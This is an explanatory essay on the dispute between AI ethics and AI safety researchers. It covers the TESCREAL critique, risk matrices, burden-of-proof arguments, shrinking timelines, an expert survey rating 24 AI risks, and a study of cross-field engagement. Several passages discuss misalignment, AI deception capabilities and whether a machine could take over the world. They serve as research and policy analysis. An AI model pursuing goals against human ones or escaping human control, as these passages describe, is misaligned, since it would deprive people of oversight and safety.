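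Gebru and Torres object to the people and ideas behind the warnings. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, the movement to radically enhance human beings through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 Truthdig conversation, Torres traced transhumanism to twentieth-century eugenicists who hoped to create a superior species. Torres, a former longtermist, also explained that in longtermist arithmetic the 1.3 billion people now in severe poverty count for very little beside the number of possible future people, which one estimate puts at 10<sup>58</sup>.

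Gebru called the result a "secular religion that aligns very well with large corporations", because it gives billionaires the task of saving humanity when they might otherwise have to answer for how they treat their workers. She had also experienced the ranking of risks herself. By her account, Google dismissed her over concerns she had raised about language models. She recalled that when CNN asked Geoffrey Hinton about those concerns, he said they were minuscule compared with his.

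Gebru and Torres give another reason, which does not depend on anyone's motives. According to the abstract of their TESCREAL paper, quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society, engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application, but they cannot properly test an undefined system such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for safety. Assessors who can't define a system will struggle to estimate how likely it is to kill everyone, though a safety researcher could reply that this is a reason not to build it.

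Safety researchers consider the charge of a corrupt ideology unfair. Bristow and colleagues report that some people inside and outside the field answer that it lumps together distinct ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people trying to prevent it believe. That reply is right about the probability of extinction, which doesn't depend on the history of transhumanism. It is a weaker answer to Gebru's complaint about whose harms get called minor. Torres supports long-term thinking about climate change and nuclear waste, so the disagreement is not simply between people who care about the future and people who don't.

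### Whether a shared grid concedes the point

In the AlgorithmWatch paper, Loi and colleagues press the objection while still taking long-term risks seriously, accepting some quantitative methods, and developing assessments of how AI affects fundamental rights. They reject the "illusion of neutrality" in calculations that seem to take no side because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. If assessors multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by virtually infinite future generations, the result outweighs any harm to people alive today. Such calculations also leave no room for the principle that benefits elsewhere cannot outweigh a violation of basic rights. Loi and colleagues think that genuine dialogue is impossible while these methods dominate.

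Sætra and Danaher's grid does not count future generations, so the objection only partly applies to it. The problem remains, though, because even without those generations, a 1% chance of extinction would mean far more expected deaths than most present harms from AI. Someone who thinks rights should not be traded off would need a rule that applies before any comparison, such as a ban on certain uses of AI.

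Loi and colleagues also give a practical reason not to assess risks one at a time. Violations of human rights could erode democracy, which could make societies worse at coordinating and leave them unable to deal with existential threats. If assessors put discrimination in one cell and extinction in another, they may miss that the first contributes to the second. Loi and colleagues accept that this needs empirical research. Sætra and Danaher could agree, since they want managers to consider all risks together.

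The critics think the main political choices come before anyone estimates a probability, when somebody picks the risks to assess, the unit of harm and the experts. A critic who agrees to include extinction and rates it at one in a billion has still helped make it a standard item on the agenda and used meeting time to discuss it.

The best reply is that the distraction claim already contains a comparison of risks. Attention to extinction is a distraction only if extinction deserves less attention than it gets, and nobody can show that without some view of how likely it is. If AI had a one in ten chance of killing everyone this decade, hardly anyone would call the warnings a distraction. This reply seems right, so critics cannot entirely avoid evaluating the risks. But it doesn't settle who should decide which risks to assess. Critics could reasonably insist on adding risks such as industry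 capture of regulators, and on rating them like the others. Some of the politics would then become part of the assessment, which would make Sætra and Danaher's line between the two harder to draw.

Sætra and Danaher's case for talking also assumes that both sides want to prevent harm from AI. The strongest critics deny that their opponents want this. Gebru says that people who dismiss present harms are helping to cause them through their work for AI companies. Assessment does not always require good faith. Medicines regulators can evaluate drugs using trial data from the companies that sell them because they can inspect the data. Nobody has comparable data on extinction, so an estimate depends more on the judgement of the person giving it, and suspicion of that person matters more. Sætra and Danaher warn that if the two sides don't engage, the result could be what Beck called "organized irresponsibility",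 in which everyone avoids responsibility for managing the risks.

For critics who will not engage, Sætra and Danaher suggest a limited truce like the one Stix and Maas had proposed, though they think its chances are perhaps slim. The two sides could support a few measures that both want, such as audits of algorithms or bans on military uses of AI. There was some basis for such a truce even in March 2023. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes a statement in which Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major criticized the pause letter as fearmongering but agreed with several of its recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media. They had proposed such measures themselves two years earlier.

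## How the paper was received and what later studies found

Nobody appears to have published a full-length reply to the commentary, and the scholars known to cite it do so briefly. Bristow and colleagues list it among calls for a more nuanced debate. The philosopher Huw Price cites it on the use of scarce resources, and the mathematician Olle Häggström cites it for its vocabulary. These citations don't show that the two camps have tried the commentary's method on each other.

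### Price and the burden of proof

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) reworks the case he and Connelly made against the *Nature* editorial. He cites Sætra and Danaher when discussing the limits on time and money. He thinks that addressing short-term and long-term risks together would waste less of these resources through inefficient specialisation.

The rule in Price's title comes from his reply with Connelly: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. He now draws a comparison with criminal courts, where the burden of proof falls on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. He argues that wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction is worse than wrongly taking it seriously, so the burden falls on those who dismiss it. Price accepts that major figures are on both sides of the AI debate, but he thinks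 the dismissive ones need to be far more certain.

The space shuttle illustrates how demanding the rule could become. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per launch, although its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. With a crew of seven, the managers' target meant 0.00007 expected deaths per launch. To keep expected deaths that low with eight billion lives at stake, the probability of disaster would have to be about 1 in 114 trillion, and nobody could show that a new technology was that safe.

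Price's own crude limit, commercial aviation's one in ten million, is much looser. But that rate is per flight, and AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. A limit of one in ten million per trained model would be very different from the same limit per century.

The obvious complaint, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", is that such a rule would forbid almost anything, because someone can always describe a bigger disaster. Price calls the complaint reasonable and answers it by again relying on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. He adds that it hardly applies to AI at present, because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny".

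Critics could reply that they dispute the claimed probabilities. Price responds that risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested numbers drawn from expert judgement, since doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason to investigate the risk, but it doesn't establish how much to spend on it. Price uses the aviation figure both as a limit on acceptable risk and to show how small a risk can be and still deserve to be taken seriously. The second use is easier to defend, and it is compatible with Sætra and Danaher's option of acknowledging a risk and tolerating it.

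### Is the risk still "long-term"?

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) proposes that everyone stop describing the two fields as near-term and long-term, a common practice of which he gives Sætra and Danaher as one example. As late as 2021, he writes, people tended to measure the time until AI could rival humanity for control in decades. A 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which he considers the best of that period, gave a median estimate of three decades. By mid-2024, many estimates had fallen below ten years. Häggström thought it confusing to call something "long-term" when many leading experts thought it might happen within the decade.

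He says openly that he sympathizes with the safety side, and he notes that the estimates get shorter closer to Silicon Valley. Not everyone has followed his advice. In 2025, Loi and colleagues still divided AI risks into current, short-term, mid-term and long-term risks.

Sætra and Danaher describe the destruction of humanity by a runaway system as both long-term and low-probability. Shorter timelines count directly against the long-term part of that description. They also weaken the analogy with the chemical company, whose executives could deal with spills now and change the business model later. If both kinds of AI risk fall within the same few years, work on them competes for the same budgets.

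The second claim is hard to test because the risk matrix doesn't specify a time period. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasters who gave roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. They also report tournament estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, which one of the tournaments defined as about 800 million deaths. On a matrix whose lowest band ends at 1%, only the 2030 estimates would fall in that band. The estimates differ partly because they concern different events, but also because they cover different periods, so a rating of "low likelihood" means little unless the assessors state the period.

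Häggström thinks the dispute depends mainly on whether the existential risk is real. He divides that question into three that a critic could challenge separately: whether a machine could far surpass people in the abilities needed to take over the world, whether people could build one in the not-too-distant future, and whether its goals would conflict with human welfare unless its makers took great care. He argues that the answer to each is probably yes, or at least that nobody can safely assume it is no.

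Häggström then speculates about the psychology of ethics researchers who dismiss the risk, because he finds their arguments weak or missing. But he addresses the evidence first, which keeps the two questions separate, as Sætra and Danaher asked. In the abstract of the published version, Häggström (2026) attributes the perceived conflict mostly to misunderstandings and suggests that both fields would do better to join forces against "AI accelerationists".

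### A panel rates 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues ran the exercise closest to the one Sætra and Danaher had in mind. Between September and November 2025 they surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The survey had three rounds, and 214 experts completed all of them.

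For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Unlike the grids that Cox criticised, which put each risk in a single cell, this method let an expert record that a risk would probably do moderate damage but had a small chance of doing far worse. The experts scored each risk twice, once assuming that nobody took extra precautions and once assuming that governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

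The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 to 5, when nobody takes extra precautions. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive pressure to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
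| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, is the risk closest to Sætra and Danaher's runaway system, but it is not in the table. The experts gave it a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe with precautions and about 17% without them. That is higher than the figure for false information. False information still ranks above misalignment because the ranking averages all five levels of harm.

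On average, experts put the chance of catastrophe from discrimination, with precautions, at between 5% and 10%. This is surprisingly close to their estimate for misalignment, given how far apart the two risks are on Sætra and Danaher's grid. One expert differed from the average, putting 70% on "substantial" harm from discrimination, 30% on "severe" harm and none on catastrophe. This expert's reason was that biased systems were spreading quickly through hiring, credit, insurance, health care and criminal justice without adequate safeguards.

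The two risks look similar partly because of how the survey defined a catastrophe. The top level covers more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, global systemic oppression, and threats to humanity's existence. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that publishes the scale, experts had to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. A $100 billion loss therefore falls in the same level as extinction. The 17% for misalignment is not an estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone, and the study can't show whether extinction deserves priority over other catastrophes.

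A shared scale also requires somebody to decide which harms are equally bad. At the middle level, 1 to 99 deaths or injuries count the same as "widespread to institutionalized discrimination". Saeri and colleagues admit that such equivalences are imperfect, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. People who think political judgments come before any estimate of probability could cite this scale as an example.

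The experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields, so the figures compare how seriously different groups of specialists take their own problems. One hundred claimed expertise in discrimination and 125 in misalignment, and the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists may be especially worried about their own subjects, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. Sætra and Danaher wanted the two sides to engage with each other's judgements, but the survey did not require discrimination researchers to rate the severity of misalignment.

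One question did ask all the experts to choose, from the full list of 24 risks, the three that concerned them most. Of the experts, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% chose the concentration of power, and 22.1% chose disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. Neither discrimination nor misalignment was in the top five. These answers fit badly with the idea of two camps, one worried about bias and the other about AI escaping human control.

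Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it, which a grid of likelihood and impact leaves out. The experts judged users and the affected public to be the most vulnerable, and gave most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. These questions bring some of the critics' concerns about power into the assessment. Saeri and colleagues think that better evidence could settle much of the disagreement about vulnerability, but that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values.

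The experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, and three rounds of exchanging reasons did not remove the disagreement. Sætra and Danaher had expected such disagreement. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) also cautions against combining the 24 probabilities into an overall forecast, because the categories overlap. The survey did not cover which precautions would work, so, like the risk matrix, it provides too little information to decide how to allocate money.

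### Do the two sides engage?

Researchers in the two fields seldom discuss each other's arguments in print. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and scored them in two ways. "Engagement" is how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. "Integration" is how far it brings the concerns of both together. High or low scores on each measure give four groups:

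- disengagement (low on both): 95.4% of papers;
- coexistence (high integration, low engagement): 72 papers;
- critical bridging (high on both): 59 papers;
- radical confrontation (high engagement, low integration): 32 papers.

The counts leave out 19 papers whose full text was not available online. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, scored the papers on scales from 1 to 4. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare groups. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where their scores differed from the model's, they read its explanation and changed their own scores if they found it convincing. This raised kappa to 0.68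 and 0.62, so the final figures partly reflect the model's influence on their scoring.

A paper on facial recognition that never mentions loss of control counts as disengaged even if its authors have nothing against safety research, so the 95.4% also shouldn't be read as a measure of hostility. The ethics half of the collection contains only papers from two conferences, AIES and FAccT, which excludes journals such as *AI and Ethics*, where Sætra and Danaher published. The safety half also includes preprints from laboratories and individual researchers. A broader collection might contain more papers about the dispute itself.

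Radical confrontation is more common in ethics papers (1.48%) than in safety papers (0.34%), while bridging is more common in safety papers (2.14%) than in ethics papers (1.19%). Häggström had a similar impression from his own reading. He expected each side to tell the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from ethics researchers. Some of the confrontation, however, is about evidence. One ethics paper in the collection objects that fears of losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack, and a safety researcher could answer that objection in a risk assessment.

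Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that AI ethics and AI safety researchers work on problems they share. One is determining what tests of AI systems can prove. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks never clearly define what they measure, and safety researchers have found that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true may be detecting negation instead. Another is how safeguards interfere with one another. For example, some methods of reducing toxic speech have biased models against marginalised groups. Hardly anyone has connected the fields' work on the dangers of many AI systems acting together. Only six of the papers in the three rare groups address that subject.

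This approach requires less of participants than Sætra and Danaher's. Two researchers can improve a benchmark without sharing a scale of harm or agreeing on the probability of extinction, and someone who would refuse to fill in a risk matrix might still take part. But like Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's search for common ground, it can't settle which field should get a grant. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh set aside cases where the two sides' goals may be incompatible, and they don't claim that bridging is the best response to every tension.

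They leave open how researchers could fit today's algorithmic bias and a future loss of control into one framework, perhaps by treating them as different degrees of unequal power and lost human agency. They also call for a shared vocabulary that distinguishes factual disputes from conflicts of values, and technical negotiation from political contest. Sætra and Danaher had asked for a similar distinction three years earlier.
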